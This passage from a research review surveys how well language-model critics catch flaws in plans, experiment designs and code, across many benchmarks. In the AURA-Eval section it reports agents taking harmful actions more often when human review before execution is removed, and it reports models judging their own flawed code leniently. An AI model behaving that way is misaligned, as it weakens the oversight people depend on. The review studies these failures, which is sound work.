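| Three-part check also removed | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| General request to reason step by step | 57.5% | 3.4 |

The last row is the most informative, because many people would write a general request to reason step by step, and it achieved almost nothing. This may be because the critic usually approved the first or second plan. The loop averaged 3.4 calls per problem, which amounts to fewer than two plans. With stricter instructions, the loop ran longer before the critic approved a plan.

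Two votes did as well as five. A tie counted as a rejection, so with two votes a single objection sent the plan back. This works well when the critic rarely raises false alarms, as it did here, but it could do a lot of harm with a critic like GPT-4 in graph colouring.

One reason to discount these gains is that the baseline uses a single call to the model, whereas self-critique uses six to 14. Huang and colleagues argue that such comparisons should be made with equal compute. But more attempts alone are unlikely to explain the improvement. The loop returns its latest plan, and the critic's verdict determines when it stops, so the loop gains only if the critic is more likely to accept a sound plan than a flawed one. It is less clear whether the critic's explanations also helped the planner, or only its verdicts.

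The best Blocksworld score also involved some outside help, because the critic was given eight example checks whose verdicts the researchers had confirmed with a validator. The examples probably made little difference, since the critic did just as well without any in the larger Blocksworld test.

A weak first prompt may be a bigger problem in another set of puzzles, each with 21 problems. In one called Movie, self-critique raised Gemini's score from 3.8% to 100%, but an earlier study that Bohnet and colleagues cite had already reached 100% by asking for step-by-step reasoning without critique. In Ferry, self-critique reached 61.9%, compared with 95% for the earlier method.

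Nor are the written checks always accurate. In one that Bohnet and colleagues print in full, the critic loses its record of where one block is and lists another as both clear and not clear, but still reaches the right verdict. (The plan printed above this check is not the one the critic goes through, presumably because of an editing mistake.)

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference seems to come from whether the critic writes out its check. One of Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld prompts told GPT-4 to reply that the plan was valid "and nothing else" if it found no flaw. To approve a plan, GPT-4 therefore had to keep track of every block without writing out its steps.

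Bohnet and colleagues tried Stechly and colleagues' critic prompts on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with problems of three to five blocks and one solved example for the planner:

| Notation | Critic gives its verdict first | Critic reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 18.5% → 19.2% | 20.3% → 29.7% |
| PDDL | 40.3% → 47.3% | 39.2% → 65.0% |

With the same model and the same puzzles, the gain ranges from less than one point to 26. Gemini gained almost nothing when it worked in English and gave its verdict first, so a newer model can't be the whole explanation. The model still matters, because reasoning first did not help GPT-4's loop in Blocksworld, and Gemma gained nothing from instructions that helped Gemini a lot.

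The type of task also matters. Bohnet and colleagues point out that a planning problem comes with its own rules, so the critic can check a plan against them one action at a time. Huang and colleagues' common-sense questions have no such rules. But clear rules are not enough by themselves. Graph colouring has very simple rules, yet GPT-4 rejected 60% of correct colourings when it reasoned step by step.

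Some rules may also be harder to check than others for the type of neural network behind language models, which is called a transformer. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, asked whether a transformer trained on short plans can learn to check longer ones. They proved that it can in what they call "well-formed" puzzles, where every listed effect of an action changes something whenever the action takes place. The network can then find out whether a fact holds by counting:

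starting value + times made true − times made false

The starting value is 1 if the fact held at the beginning and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 if the fact holds now and 0 otherwise.

In a simple example, a bag can hold balls of different colours, and each action adds or removes a colour. If a plan may add red only when the bag has no red, a critic can always tell whether red is in the bag by subtracting removals from additions. If the plan may also add red when it is already there, with no effect, two additions and one removal leave a count of 1 although the red is gone. The critic then has to find the last action that affected red, and Sarrof and colleagues proved that transformers can't be expected to learn this for plans of any length. They reached the same conclusion for some puzzles with conditional effects, where what an action does depends on the state at the time.

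Their experiments agreed with the theory. They trained small transformers on plans of up to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. Accuracy stayed high in well-formed puzzles but fell as plans got longer in the version of the bag puzzle that allows pointless additions. In Lights Out, where pressing a light also switches its neighbours, the network did no better than chance. When the researchers rewrote Lights Out as a well-formed puzzle, with a separate action for every combination of lights, the network judged the longer plans perfectly.

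These networks output a verdict directly after reading the plan, so the results don't show what a large model can do when it writes out every state. But the results are a reason not to generalise from Blocksworld, which meets the definition of a well-formed puzzle. The phone-number migration falls outside that definition because step 3 has a conditional effect, in which the script copies a number only if the row has no new value yet.

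All these self-critique experiments used chat models from 2023 and 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, may check each state without being told to, so the wording of the prompt would matter less. In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues concluded that success in planning depends mainly on the underlying model, and that the differences between prompting strategies are fragile. But they also used older models, and most of their tests concerned planning, not self-critique.

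A better model would still need to know what to check. Removing the rules from the critic's prompt lowered Gemini's score by only about five points, but Blocksworld is a textbook puzzle, and Gemini had probably seen its rules many times in training. Nobody has written down the preconditions for the shop's migration, so the critic has to work them out. For example, another program might read the old column every night to send delivery messages. If nobody mentioned that program, the critic could check the repaired plan action by action, find that every precondition it knew of was satisfied, and approve a migration that stops the messages.

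## How well do critics judge plans written in ordinary language?

Most real plans, like the phone-number migration, are written in ordinary prose, and no program can decide whether they are sound. To score a critic on such plans, researchers need another source of correct answers. Some insert a flaw into a design that experts have already accepted, while others have people mark the faulty steps by hand.

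### Choosing the sounder of two experiments

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, planted flaws in experiment proposals based on machine-learning papers that leading conferences had selected for talks or special mention. Language models, mostly Claude Opus 4.6, extracted the design of an experiment, wrote it up as a proposal, and made a copy with one methodological flaw. Further model calls checked that the proposal matched the paper, that the edit changed the experiment, and that a reader could detect the flaw without the paper. The final set has 1,858 pairs from 981 papers. The median proposal has about 1,050 words, and the median edit changes about 20 words, or 2% of the text.

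Ebadian and colleagues sort the flaws into eight types. The table illustrates six of them with an imaginary experiment that tests whether a new training method helps image-recognition programs work in poor light.

| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | In the imaginary experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded comparison | Something else changes along with the thing under test | The new method also uses a larger network |
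| Blocked mechanism | The setup removes the situation in which the method would help | All the test photos show bright daylight |
| Measurement mismatch | The measure doesn't fit the claim | The experiment measures training time |
| Unfair comparison | One side gets an advantage | The researchers tune only the new method |
| Unmet theoretical prerequisite | The setup violates the conditions of a theorem it relies on | The margin of error assumes independent photos, but they are frames from one video |
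| Data leakage | The method uses information it should not have | Some test photos are also in the training set |

Confounded comparisons account for 20.5% of the pairs and data leakage for 2.8%.

Each model read the research question and both designs, then chose the one it judged more methodologically sound. It did this twice, with the order of the designs swapped, and got credit only if it chose the published design both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the first design would score 0%.

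Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Fable 5 declined to answer some or all of the question on 7.8% of the pairs. It scored 79.6% on the rest, or 73.5% if refusals count as errors. Opus 4.6 scored only 43%, although it chose correctly in about 66% of single presentations. It was right in both orders on 43% of the pairs, in just one order on 47%, and in neither on 10%. (Opus 4.6 had also planted the flaws, which may have affected its score in either direction.)

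### Seeing the flaw and choosing it anyway

For every pair that a model judged correctly in only one order, Ebadian and colleagues had Opus 4.7 compare the model's reasoning with a description of the planted flaw. In 92% of these cases for Opus 4.6, the reasoning had identified the exact change and why it mattered, so its correct answers were mostly not luck. Opus 4.6 still chose the flawed design when the same two designs came in the other order.

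Most of the models tested showed the same pattern to some degree and usually did better when the sound design came first. Ebadian and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suggest that reading the flawed design first may distort the model's judgment of the sound one.

The models' explanations help show why they chose wrongly. Some treated detail as a sign of rigour. One model noticed that the flawed design leaked information to the method under test, but still preferred it because it disclosed the leak, while the other design left the procedure unspecified. Some treated common practice as proof of validity and chose the more conventional design, even though the convention was the flaw. Others repeated the flawed proposal's own justification, or claimed to remember the original paper but got it wrong. One model called the exclusion of failed cases a red flag when the proposals were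 shown in one order and a perfect solution when the order was reversed.

A critic may therefore approve a bad step if it comes with a good-sounding reason. Suppose step 5 of the migration read "Delete the old column promptly, in line with good data-protection practice." The step would be just as destructive, but it would now include a rationale and cite an accepted practice.

If models notice flaws but give them too little weight, a prompt that directs attention to flaws should help. Ebadian and colleagues tested this on 896 hard pairs, which at least one of three strong models had failed. They tried four changes:

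1. They told the model that one design contained a planted flaw and asked which one.
2. They also named the type of flaw.
3. They did not mention a planted flaw, but supplied reviewers' notes on both designs, sorted into critical, notable and minor concerns.
4. They combined all of these.

Each change to the original prompt improved results for both Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Naming the type of flaw gave the largest additional gain. Reviewers' notes helped Opus 4.7 more than Gemini. Opus 4.7 did best with all the changes combined, while Gemini did not improve further once the prompt named the type of flaw.

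The notes are the most useful of these results in practice, because someone reviewing a new proposal doesn't know whether it contains a flaw, let alone which type. They suggest using one call to list and rank the concerns and another to make the decision. Some of the gain may be luck, though, because these two models' earlier failures helped determine which pairs counted as hard. Telling a critic that a flaw exists could also lead it to find fault with a sound plan, which the test can't show because every pair contains a flawed design.

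On a sample of 1,000 pairs, every model with adjustable effort also became more accurate when it produced more text before answering, though with diminishing returns. But Opus 5 at its lowest effort setting matched or beat most other models at their highest.

### One proposal at a time

A person who asks for a review usually has one proposal rather than a sound version and a flawed version to compare. Ebadian and colleagues therefore had models rate each design separately for soundness, on a scale from 0 to 100. They averaged three ratings per design and counted a pair as correct if the published version scored higher. A tie received half credit, so guessing would yield 50%.

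Every model scored 4 to 19 percentage points lower than in the side-by-side test. Opus 5 again came first, but with only 68.8%. In the side-by-side test, it had chosen correctly in more than 85% of single presentations. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.6%. Attempts to improve the prompt, including a separate scoring guide for each item, did not close the gap.

Even 68.8% may overstate the critic's ability. A model that rates the sound design 75 and the flawed one 74 gets full credit, but both ratings fall in the band that the instructions label "sound", so it would approve both designs. Because the test has no threshold for rejection, it doesn't measure recall or the false-alarm rate.

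The benchmark makes the models look worse than they would on ordinary flaws, for two reasons. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a group of models had solved in both orders, so the scores only cover flaws that are hard to spot. Some of the remaining pairs are also faulty. The researchers recruited 92 people with graduate training in machine learning to review 210 items, one person per item. After seeing the planted flaw, the reviewers judged 166 of the items valid. They rejected the others mostly because the change seemed to be a legitimate alternative or a trade-off.

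Hard items were overrepresented in this sample, so Ebadian and colleagues reweighted it to match the full set. They estimated that 86% of the pairs are valid, with a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 91%. Only 66% of the items that the three strongest models in the comparison all missed were valid, so some of the models' apparent errors are probably defensible answers.

People also found the flaws hard to spot. Before learning which design was the published one, the reviewers picked it for 59% of the items, even though the interface highlighted the differences. This suggests that a human reviewer would not easily correct the model's mistakes, but it is not a fair measure of human ability, because the sample favoured difficult items and people could answer "unclear".

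Ebadian and colleagues call the accuracies they measured optimistic for real oversight, because a real proposal may have several interacting flaws and no matching sound version. That seems right for flaws as subtle as these, but a critic would presumably do better on obvious flaws, which the filter mostly removed.

### Searching a whole paper for one error

A critic that works alone must also find the right passage. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 713 altered copies of machine-learning papers, each with one planted error that undermined a main claim. The papers described finished work, but many of the same mistakes can occur in plans. The models read the whole paper and returned up to ten passages, most suspicious first. Xi and colleagues asked them specifically for errors because earlier work had found that models miss more errors when writing a general review.

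| Model | Error in first passage | Error in first three | Error in first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT 5 leads at ten passages partly because it returned more of them, typically nine to Gemini's four. It averaged about 8.5 passages per copy but found the planted error in only 39% of the copies, so most of its passages pointed to something else. Some of the other passages may have identified real errors in the published papers, so these figures don't give a false-alarm rate.

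GPT 5's 61% miss rate applies only to serious errors that passed a difficulty check, not to serious errors in general. GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro planted the errors, and Xi and colleagues discarded any that the same model could find in a fresh session. In this check, GPT 5 found 726 of 1,358 of its own errors, or 53%, when told that the paper contained one. Like the difficulty filter in *Tampered ML*, the check makes the benchmark useful for ranking models but less useful for estimating how many ordinary mistakes they would catch.

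People judged 110 of 118 planted errors to be valid scientific errors, and the automatic scoring agreed closely with human scoring. But all five models date from 2025, so newer ones may do considerably better.

### Research plans that failed

Flaws that models introduce while planning may differ from flaws that people plant in a plan. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) documents some flaws that models introduced in four attempts to take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper with little human help. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the hypotheses and experiment plans, and Claude models wrote and ran the code. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper that a conference for AI-written research accepted.

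One of the failed projects concerned a planning method for unpredictable environments. Its plan had at least three flaws:

- The test was too easy. It used FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent crosses ice without falling into holes. The new method and the method it was compared with both had a catastrophe rate of zero, so the result couldn't favour either.
- The plan called for a single run with one random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices. One run can't separate a real effect from chance.
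- The models recommended the experiment as feasible within six hours on one graphics processor. In practice, the training program completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour.

Another project's plan was to train its system on a fixed dataset, even though the method it built on, Dreamer, has to collect new data as it learns.

According to Trehan and Chopra, the models did not recognise that the first test was too simple, even when they reflected on it. The agent that evaluated the results recognised it afterwards, but a critic of plans has to predict the two zeros in the results table, which is much harder than noticing them. Human experts did somewhat better in advance. When Trehan and Chopra showed them the idea, two warned that it would be difficult to carry out, and one also noticed that the description left out a necessary component.

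These cases are only weak evidence about critics. Claude Opus 4.1 reviewed the ideas with four different prompts, but before the detailed plans existed, and none of the system's six agents was a dedicated critic of plans. There were four projects and no count of the flaws the models caught, so the attempts show what kinds of mistakes get through but not how often.

### Household tasks

Critics have done much better on instructions for everyday tasks. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) used records of people performing tasks such as making coffee or setting a table in a simulated home. A judge model read the goal and the sequence of actions, marked redundant, irrelevant or contradictory actions for removal, and noted any that were missing. A planner model then applied the changes, and the process repeated for up to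 five rounds.

Hariharan and colleagues scored the judges against human labels on 1,408 actions. The last two columns give the range over four different planner models.

| Judge | Recall, one review | Precision, one review | Recall, repeated review | Precision, repeated review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 85–90% | 80–91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 62–68% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 84–89% | 96–99% |
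| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 75–81% | 89–93% |
| Fixed rules | 22% | 71% | – | – |

The abstract reports up to 90% recall and 100% precision, but no judge achieved both. o4-mini reached 90% recall with DeepSeek-R1 as planner, but its precision was 80%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 100% precision as a judge but missed about a third of the errors. Gemini 2.5 as both judge and planner had the best balance, with 89% recall and 99% precision.

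Repeated review did not always help either. It improved Gemini's results on both measures but did not improve DeepSeek-R1's recall. With o4-mini, it caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. False alarms can damage a plan because the planner carries out the judge's instructions without checking them. In one plan for setting a dinner table, the judge recommended removing an action that picked up a plate for a second use. Judges also flagged preparatory steps that the task needed.

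Hariharan and colleagues report that 96.5% of the sequences needed no further changes after three rounds. This shows that the judge had stopped flagging errors, but the plans could still contain some. They also argue that the number of errors shrinks with each round, which assumes that revisions don't add errors on average.

The judges most often caught errors visible within a few lines, such as switching off a microwave before switching it on. They tended to miss connections between distant steps, such as picking up an object long before using it. In the migration, the deletion is right next to the comparison that depends on the deleted data, so this kind of judge might well catch the flaw. It would be more likely to miss the flaw if forty other steps separated the two.

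Two differences limit the comparison with experiment proposals. First, many of the marked actions are only wasteful. Someone who picks up a remote control while making dinner can still make dinner, so the action isn't a flaw in the sense used for plans elsewhere. Second, the goals are familiar and concrete, whereas judging an experiment requires understanding what its result would prove.

### Noticing that an action would do harm

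A plan can achieve its goal and still do harm. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice this just before they act. They took 157 records of agents using tools, all with risks that came from ordinary use rather than an attacker. They cut each record off at a critical point and had a model write the next thought and action. They changed one aspect of the situation at a time to produce 1,249 test items, which they ran on 20 models. In one example, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in the original version and an intensive-care monitor in the altered one.

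The benchmark separates two kinds of situation. In some items, at least one action does what the user asked and avoids the risk. In the others, no such action exists, so the agent should warn the user, ask for confirmation, suggest something else or refuse. These are the shares of unsafe actions:

| Models | A safe way to do the task exists | No safe way exists |
|---|---|---|
| Leading general-purpose models | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
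| Other general-purpose open-weight models | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

The second column resembles a critic's rate of missed flaws, because the only safe response is to object. Even the leading models went wrong in more than a quarter of these cases. The leading models rarely refused tasks they could have done safely, which is the closest equivalent to a false alarm. Models with special safety training refused such tasks more often than other open-weight models.

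Models missed some kinds of risk more often than others. In items with no safe way to do the task, the average share of unsafe actions was 60% when the change reduced oversight (the chance for someone to review or stop an action before it takes effect) and 57% when it made the action affect more people or things. The share was 41% when the change made the target more vulnerable and 38% when it made the action's direct result more harmful. Models seem to respond more to how bad an action looks than to the circumstances that make it dangerous.

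Oversight had the clearest effect. Shang and colleagues took cases in which a model had acted safely and changed the situation. When they removed the review before execution, 45 of 86 cases became unsafe, compared with 14 of 78 when they increased the number of people or things affected. In one case, models at first held back from sending customers' personal data to an outside party, but they sent the same data once the user had authorised the sharing in advance and was no longer available. A shop owner who approves the migration in advance and then boards a plane creates much the same situation, just when an independent objection would be most valuable.

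A panel of three language models decided which actions were unsafe. A similar panel of five agreed with human labels 78.6% of the time on a sample. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but the gaps in the table are far larger.

*AURA-Eval* tests the model that is about to act, not a separate critic reviewing its plan. A critic asked directly whether an action could do harm might do better. But unsafe actions most often followed reasoning that did not identify the risk at all, and a second copy of the model might miss it too. In other cases, the model described the risk in its reasoning and went ahead anyway. Even when Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had spelled out the possible consequences, about half of its actions were unsafe. A separate critic with the power to block an action could help in these cases.

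*StepGuard* (2026) describes Safiron, a guard model from 2025, as judging an agent's complete plan before execution, unlike guards that check one tool call at a time. Safiron's training examples come from AuraGen, which writes harmless plans and inserts risks into them. According to *DRAFT* (2026), AuraGen controls the type and difficulty of each risk and uses another model to filter out poor examples. The examples can include a safe or risky label, the type of risk and an explanation. *TRACE* (2026) describes Pre-Exec Bench, the benchmark introduced alongside Safiron, in almost the same way.

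Inserting risks lets researchers count misses and false alarms separately for each type of harm, which would be more informative than a single accuracy figure. But a guard that catches inserted risks may do worse on those a planner introduces by accident, just as GPT-4 judged deliberately damaged answers to the planning puzzles more accurately than its own mistakes. *StepGuard* also points out that AuraGen labels whole plans, not individual steps. The correct label for the migration would be "risky", but the shop would need the explanation to learn that the problem is step 5.

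## How many real bugs do critics find in code before it is accepted?

To score a reviewer of code, researchers need to know which changes were wrong. They find out in one of three ways, and each distorts the score differently:

| Answer key | What counts as a bug | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | The code fails a test that neither the author nor the critic has seen | No test covers some bugs, and some tests are stricter than the request |
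| Known defects | Developers later found the bug and fixed it | The list leaves out every bug that nobody has found yet |
| Human review comments | A reviewer raised the problem at the time | The list leaves out bugs the reviewer missed and includes matters of taste |

If a programmer submitted the phone-number migration as a pull request, a hidden test might run the script on a few sample numbers and check the results. If they all convert correctly, the script passes, and the study counts any objection to the deletion as a false alarm. A list of known defects would include the deletion only if somebody later noticed the damage and traced it to this change. And if the human reviewer asked only for a clearer column name, a study that scores critics against the reviewer's comments would give full credit for complaining about the name and none for pointing out the deletion.

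### Ten models review 2,180 implementations

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), at Amazon, used hidden tests in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They built 280 chains of 20 programming requests each from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. A language model wrote each request from tests that the original developers had added. A coding agent works through the chain one request at a time, each in a new conversation, building on its earlier code. Nobody tells the agent whether that code passed.

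The review experiment used 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models and paired each with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request in another attempt. Each of the ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations. Because of the pairing, a reviewer couldn't do well just by distrusting code from weak models or code for difficult requests.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | J |
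|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 |

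(Reviewers could also abstain, so J doesn't always follow exactly from the other two columns.)

Seven reviewers were lenient and accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41–58% of the correct code. GPT-6 Astra rejected more than half of the wrong implementations, but it rejected correct ones almost as often (J = 0.01). It rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one in 8.6% of the pairs, and its J implies that it got nearly 8% backwards. Opus 5.5 judged 18.8% of the pairs correctly and about 4% backwards, so it has some ability to tell wrong code from correct code, though not much.

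These error rates matter more when most of the code is sound. In the chains, agents introduced a new failure on 8.6% of requests. At that base rate, about 22% of Opus 5.5's rejections would be correct, and 7.3% of the code it approved would be wrong. About 9% of GPT-6 Astra's rejections would be correct, which is hardly better than rejecting code at random.

The experiment also had models review their own code. The three GPT models were much more lenient with it, even though Cuadron and Gupta had removed identifying details from the code's history. Each accepted 68–82% of its own wrong implementations, compared with 37–52% of those by other authors, and rejected 14–34% of its own correct implementations, compared with 45–61% of the others'. These two differences nearly cancel, so the GPT models were no better at telling correct code from wrong code when it was their own. Opus 5.5 accepted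 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of other models'. Models may be more lenient with their own code because they interpret an ambiguous request the same way as author and as reviewer.

### What the reviewers could see and run

Cuadron and Gupta limit their conclusion to reviewers "with the information given here". Each reviewer worked in a fresh copy of the project, with up to 60 model calls, 45 minutes for running programs and 90 minutes in total. It could write and run its own tests but did not see the hidden tests.

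In 94–98% of the reviews, the reviewers' tests ran and exercised the code under review, but those tests failed the wrong implementation and passed its correct counterpart only 2–13% of the time. A test written by a model checks the code against the model's own understanding of the request, which may be wrong or incomplete.

The agent's own tests had the same weakness. Submissions that passed them still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. In a separate check, four models wrote tests from the request alone. The original developers' correct code passed these tests in only 30–56% of cases, so they would raise many false alarms.

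Reviewers may have been unable to recognise some of the wrong implementations from the request alone. About 95% of the wrong implementations were built on a project with no earlier failure. Across all the chains, 38.5% of such first failures did everything the new request asked but broke something that had worked before. In one chain, GPT-5.6 added three markers that a programmer can attach to a function to turn it into a command. When the next request asked for markers that work in combination, GPT-5.6 rewrote them, and two of the three stopped working on their own. The second request hadn't mentioned using the markers on their own, so a reviewer who knew only that request would have had little reason to object. Cuadron and Gupta don't print the reviewers' instructions or say whether reviewers also received the earlier requests.

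Some hidden tests may also have been unfair. When a judge model re-ran the doubtful failures from the chains, it found the test at fault in 795 of all 4,787 failures (17%). Unfair tests probably don't explain the reviewers' poor results, though. Even if 17% of the supposedly wrong implementations were acceptable and Opus 5.5 accepted all of them, it would still have accepted 72% of the rest.

### What a reliable signal adds

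The same models could often repair their work when given external feedback that it was wrong. After each failed request except the last, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent that verification had failed, without explaining why, and allowed one repair. The average share of chains that ended with all hidden tests passing rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from one percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3 and was statistically significant for seven of the ten models. But the repairs also did some damage, as the share of chains in which working code broke at some point rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

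In another experiment, two agents stayed in the conversation in which they had made the mistake. The researchers compared repeated bare rejections with a single message that named the failing tests. These are the shares of mistakes that the agents repaired:

| Feedback | GPT-5.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rejection, one round | 30% | 31% |
| Bare rejection, up to three rounds | 44% | 48% |
| Bare rejection, up to eight rounds | 54% | 59% |
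| Failing tests named, one round | 46% | 47% |

Naming the tests once therefore helped about as much as three rounds of bare rejection. It helped even more when each repair started in a new conversation. In that setting, Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its mistakes after one message that named the tests and 28.8% after four bare rejections. GPT-6.1 repaired 37.1% and 14.4%, respectively. This agrees with the Blocksworld results, where GPT-4 also did better when it was told what had gone wrong.

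A real critic would sometimes reject correct work, so the researchers also simulated false rejections on 100 chains. Every failed request triggered the message, and so did a random share of the correct ones. The agents again stayed in one conversation, and a chain counted as complete only if every request had passed before the agent moved on.

| Correct work rejected | GPT-5.6 completes | GPT-6 Astra completes |
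|---|---|---|
| No messages at all | 44% | 49% |
| None | 60% | 64% |
| 10% | 58% | 64% |
| 20% | 54% | 58% |
| 30% | 46% | 61% |
| 40% | 49% | 53% |
| 50% | 47% | 53% |

Rejecting one in ten correct submissions reduced the gain by at most two points. Rejecting half of them reduced GPT-5.6's 16-point gain by 13 points and GPT-6 Astra's 15-point gain by 11. With only 100 chains, differences of a few points between neighbouring rows could easily be due to chance.

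After a false rejection, the agents changed the correct code about 99% of the time, and about 98% of the new versions still passed. False rejections mainly created extra work. At the highest rate of false rejection, about a third of all model calls went into repairing code that was already correct. False rejections were riskier when the repair began in a new conversation, where 4–11% of them led the agents to break something that had worked.

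The simulated critic never missed a failure, but GPT-6 Astra as a reviewer missed 40% of wrong code and rejected 58% of correct code. A system that acted on its verdicts alone would probably gain even less than the bottom row suggests.

### Known defects in old pull requests

Pereira and colleagues started with bugs that developers had reported and fixed in well-known Python projects. For each bug, they traced the repaired lines to the pull request that had last changed them, then tested whether a critic reviewing that pull request would have found the bug. The test covered 174 bugs. Developers had accepted all of these pull requests, so the bugs had got through whatever review the projects carried out. A critic scored against the comments from those reviews would probably get no credit for finding any of them.

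Four models reviewed the changes, first in a single call and then in a loop where each model criticised and revised its own review. The best results came from the loop, where GPT-5-mini found 33.7% of the bugs and GPT-5.2 found 33.0%. The loop improved every model's result, by 3 to 13 percentage points, although GPT-5.2's gain was not statistically significant. Self-critique of reviews seems more useful than most of the self-critique of plans described earlier, perhaps because a second look at the code can add an objection without damaging anything.

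In the loop, the two GPT-5 models caught 46% and 49% of the high-severity bugs, and about 27% of the medium-severity ones. Gemini Code Assist, the only commercial reviewer in the comparison, found fewer bugs than seven of the eight other systems. Google does not disclose which model the tool uses, so the cause could be the model, the instructions, or a deliberate preference for fewer comments.

The one-third figure could be too high or too low. Before the test, Claude Opus 4.5 removed bugs that it judged impossible to detect from the code alone, which makes the remaining ones easier to find. But the last change to a faulty line isn't always the one that introduced the fault, so some critics may have reviewed a change that only moved or reformatted the line. The scoring is also approximate because language models decide whether a comment describes the known bug. One of these models agreed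 with the majority of three expert developers on 72% of 60 comments, and the experts often disagreed with each other.

Every pull request in the set contains a bug, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a critic would reject sound code. Pereira and colleagues conclude that these systems should assist human reviewers rather than decide what gets merged.

### Agreement with human reviewers

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) collected 350 pull requests with their human reviewers' comments and tested eight models on 100 of them. Given the changed lines and a short summary, each model found 21–31% of the issues the reviewers had raised. DeepSeek V3 scored highest, but three other models were within two percentage points of it.

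A judge model sorted the critics' comments into those that matched a human comment, those that were plausible but matched no human comment, and those that were false or referred to code that wasn't shown. On average, 19% of GPT-4o's comments and 42% of Llama 3.3 70B's fell into the last group. Plausible comments do not count towards the share of issues found, and a model's overall score drops if they make up more than 70% of its comments. A critic can therefore lose points for finding many real bugs that the humans missed.

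Kumar also varied how much context the models received. One version added extracts from the surrounding code, and another added outlines of the tests as well. All eight models had lower overall scores with the full context than with only the changed lines and summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.190 to 0.135 with the code extracts and to 0.122 with the test outlines added, on a scale that combines issues found, precision and penalties for bad comments. The drop was largest for issues that require knowledge of the surrounding code, where more context should have helped. Kumar describes the decline as monotonic, but two models' scores rose slightly when the test outlines were added.

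Kumar attributes this result to models struggling to keep their attention on the changed lines. That may be right, but even the longest version had only about 2,500 tokens, a few pages of text. The added material may instead have displaced some of the changed code. The program that assembled the context had a target of 40% changed code and left out any file that didn't fit. The result is a reason to be careful about giving a critic a fixed set of extracts, but it provides little evidence about a critic that can open whichever files it needs.

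### Does a larger model review better?

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) compared five models on 100 planted bugs and 50 real pull requests. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, found 29% of the bugs, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 25%. However, 56% of Sonnet's comments were correct, compared with 49% of Haiku's.

The difference was larger on an outside benchmark run by the company Martian, which has 136 problems that people selected from 50 real pull requests. Haiku found 56 of them and Sonnet 30, but Haiku also made about twice as many comments. Haiku's precision was only slightly lower (33% against 35%), so Sonnet seems to have left out comments that would have been about as good as the ones it made. Haiku's result placed it ninth on Martian's public ranking, between the commercial reviewers GitHub Copilot and CodeRabbit.

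*SWE-PRBench* asked for about four to six issues per pull request, and the same two models found almost the same share, 31% and 30%. This suggests that Haiku's advantage comes largely from how readily it comments, which a different prompt could change. The advantage is therefore weak evidence that small models understand code better.

Kumar and colleagues also report much lower scores on real bugs than on planted ones. Haiku's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1, fell from 0.847 on planted bugs to 0.066 on real ones. Some decline is plausible because the real changes were longer, with a median of 117 lines compared with five for the changes containing planted bugs.

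But the real examples were pull requests that fixed bugs, and the answer key marked the lines that the fix had removed or changed. The paper doesn't mention reversing the fixes before the models reviewed them. If the models saw the pull requests as submitted, the bugs were already gone, and a good reviewer would have had nothing to report. One table also gives two models combined a lower recall than one of them alone, which is impossible if the combination keeps every finding. And the project belongs to VibeOps, a company that sells code review. For these reasons, the 0.066 is not a reliable estimate of how well critics review real code.

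### Why the results differ

Critics performed much better in other experiments than in the one at Amazon. In Mahmud's circuit tests, they rejected 96% of the faulty modules. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the three Claude models had a combined J of 0.33, more than twice the best result at Amazon.

The type of mistake probably explains much of this. A single circuit module contains everything needed to find the fault. The mistakes in the chains had got past an agent that tested its work almost every time, and many damaged features that the request didn't mention. Breaking the nightly program that reads the shop's old column would be such a mistake. Finding one requires knowing what the rest of the project depends on.

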